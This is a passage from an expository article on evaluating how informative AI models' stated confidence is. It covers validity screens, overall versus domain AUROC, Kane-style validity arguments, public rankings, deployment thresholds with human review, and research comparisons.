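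They also object to preliminary tests because researchers usually treat a failure to reject normality as proof that the data are normal, when the sample may be too small to reveal that they aren't. Cacioli's screen had the same fault until he added its fourth rule.

### Overall or domain scores first?

One reason to start with the overall score is that it is more precise than the domain scores. In the atlas, each model's overall AUROC was similar across random halves of the questions, but its pattern across domains mostly differed between halves. An evaluator who starts with the six domain scores may try to explain a difference that is only noise.

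However, pooling can distort the screen's verdict as well as the scores. Take the earlier example of a model that states 95% on 100 easy questions, of which it gets 90 right, and 70% on 100 hard questions, of which it gets 50 right. With a cut point of 90, the screen gives these results:

| Questions | L | Fp | Contrast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0.17 | 0.36 | −0.48 | Valid |
| Easy | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | Indeterminate |
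| Hard | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | Invalid |

The overall verdict is Valid because the model states less confidence on hard questions, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either set. An evaluator who screened only the pooled answers and then reported domain scores would wrongly assume both domains had passed.

Domain scores may also suit the intended use better than an overall score, which depends on how many questions the evaluator took from each domain. The atlas has 250 questions from each of six domains, and few users will ask about those domains in equal proportions.

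The evaluator can calculate the scores in any order, since they all come from the same answers, and only has to choose the main one in advance. If users will ask about many subjects in roughly the same proportions as the test, the main score should be the overall score. Otherwise it should be the score for the relevant domain, even though its interval will be wider.

To claim that confidence is informative in a particular domain, an evaluator has to test it there, but few data sets contain enough errors. In Cacioli's simulations, the rules classified the weakly informative pattern as Valid 77% of the time with 40 errors. With 20 errors among 250 questions, which is typical of a domain in the atlas, they would do so only about half the time.

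Getting at least 35 errors in each of six domains takes about 2,100 questions if the model is 90% accurate, and 4,200 if it is 95% accurate. Screening each domain separately also makes it more likely that an uninformative signal will pass by chance. If random responses pass a single screen 2% to 4% of the time, they will pass at least one of six screens 11% to 22% of the time.

When domains have few errors, an interval for each domain's AUROC is more useful than a long list of Indeterminate verdicts. The evaluator can also screen only the domains where someone will rely on the model's confidence.

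### Which claims depend on which checks?

Research on educational and psychological tests offers a more general way to decide what has to come first. Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* treats validity as a property of the claims people base on a score, so the same test can support one claim but not another. A researcher sets out the steps from the test responses to the claim, lists the assumptions behind each step, and judges whether they are plausible.

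*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's method, describes four such steps, or inferences. The table shows how they apply to stated confidence.

| Inference | What the evaluator claims | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The confidences came from the model and the grades are right | Audit of replies and grades |
| Generalisation | Results would be similar on more questions of the same kind | Screen and overall measures, with intervals |
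| Extrapolation | Results apply to the questions and prompts in actual use | Domain scores, other prompts, a sample of real requests |
| Implications | Acting on the confidence does more good than harm | Error rates and costs at the chosen threshold |

The audit comes first because bad grades undermine every later claim. The screen and the overall measures support the same inference, so they can be done in either order. Domain scores help with extrapolation, which matters only if the claim goes beyond the questions in the test.

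Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt this approach to machine-learning benchmarks. Following Kane, they compare the argument to a bridge that one failed span can make unsafe, and they advise researchers to concentrate on the weakest points. For stated confidence, the weakest point is often extrapolation, since results on keep-or-withdraw questions did not predict how well the same models' numerical confidence worked on exam questions. An evaluator with a limited budget may therefore learn more from testing a second prompt or a sample of real requests than from computing another measure on the same answers.

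Their procedure also gives a better response to a failed screen than stopping, which is to narrow the unsupported claim and test it again. If a model is Invalid at a cut point of 50, the evaluator can report that a threshold of 50 would let almost every error through, and then use the AUROC to find out whether a higher threshold might work.

Two well-supported inferences don't necessarily combine into a third. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives an invented example from legal research. In one study, a model answers 90% of test questions correctly when it is given the relevant texts. In another, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a different system, which searches for its own sources. Neither study tests for omissions. If the second system leaves out an important case in 20% of its drafts, and the lawyers check only the citations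 that are there, a fifth of the final memos will contain a serious fault.

Reynolds recommends describing each study by its system, cases, conditions, outcome and period, then comparing these descriptions wherever one result is meant to support the next. For stated confidence, the conditions include the prompt and scale. A Valid verdict for keep-or-withdraw answers in April doesn't support a claim about percentages in October unless someone has tested the connection.

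### A public ranking

A public ranking should include every model that gave enough usable replies, with its AUROC, interval, error count and screening result in the same row. Leaving out models that failed the screen would hide the worst results, and some developers might prefer being left out to ranking last. It would also make the remaining models look slightly better than they are.

A ranking of models can be more reliable than the scores it is based on. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by following the original method. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their order stayed the same.

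Confidence rankings have some support, but it is limited. Models' AUROCs were strongly correlated between two samples of MMLU questions, although keep-or-withdraw results did not predict the AUROCs. The title of a ranking based on MMLU should therefore name the question set and the prompt, and the ranking should not be presented as a general measure of how well models assess their own answers.

Reporting each model's score in each domain would mostly add noise to a test the size of the atlas. The organisers could first report each domain's average across all models, then add the individual scores once the test contains enough errors.

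### A deployment threshold

A company that wants to withhold doubtful answers may not need a public benchmark. In another of Reynolds's examples, an employment-law group in Ontario wants to use an AI tool for two kinds of research request. The group can sample its own requests and count the faults in the memos after a lawyer has reviewed them. It doesn't first have to show that the model is good at legal reasoning, because the evidence from its own requests replaces that step.

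For stated confidence, the company can collect replies from the finished system, grade them, and set the cut point at the threshold it plans to use. L is the share of errors the system will let through, and Fp is the share of correct answers it will withhold. The screen's rates are the same numbers as the main results, so either step can come first. The company should judge these rates by how serious each kind of mistake is, not by Cacioli's limits of 0.95 and 0.50. If it uses these replies to choose among several thresholds, it needs new replies to estimate how well the chosen threshold works.

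The company should check each type of request separately if error rates or costs differ between types. Cacioli also advises testing discrimination on the content a system will see, and warns against looking up a model's domain scores in his atlas instead.

Human review needs to be tested separately. Suppose a system makes 100 errors and its threshold sends 60 of them to reviewers, who caught 90% of errors in an earlier trial. At that rate, they would catch 54 and leave 46 of the original 100. But if these errors are harder to spot than those in the trial, and the reviewers catch only half, 70 will remain. Reynolds recommends scoring the same outputs before and after review, which would reveal the shortfall.

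### A research comparison

Suppose reasoning training improves discrimination, raising the true AUROC from 0.55 to 0.60, and each model's estimate has a standard error of 0.04. If a researcher studying this effect drops the models that fail a significance screen, the remaining models will average about 0.60 without reasoning training and 0.62 with it. The measured difference will be less than half the true one, and the screen will have removed far more models without reasoning training than with it.

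The main comparison should therefore include every model with usable data. The researcher can repeat it without the models that failed and report both results. The researcher should also count how many exclusions in each group had other causes, such as missing confidences, because reasoning training might affect how often a model follows the reply format.

The researcher should choose the cut point, the main measure and any domains before collecting the data. If any rules have to change later, the report should show how much the result depends on them. Oliveira set his penalties for flat confidence after seeing the data. When he tried nine plausible pairs of thresholds, Gemini 2.5 Flash's 47-point gap ranged from 30 to 56 points. He advises deriving the thresholds again before using them on other models. Cacioli's screening rules have the same weakness, so a researcher who adopts them should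 fix them in advance and treat the new study as a test of the rules as well as the models.
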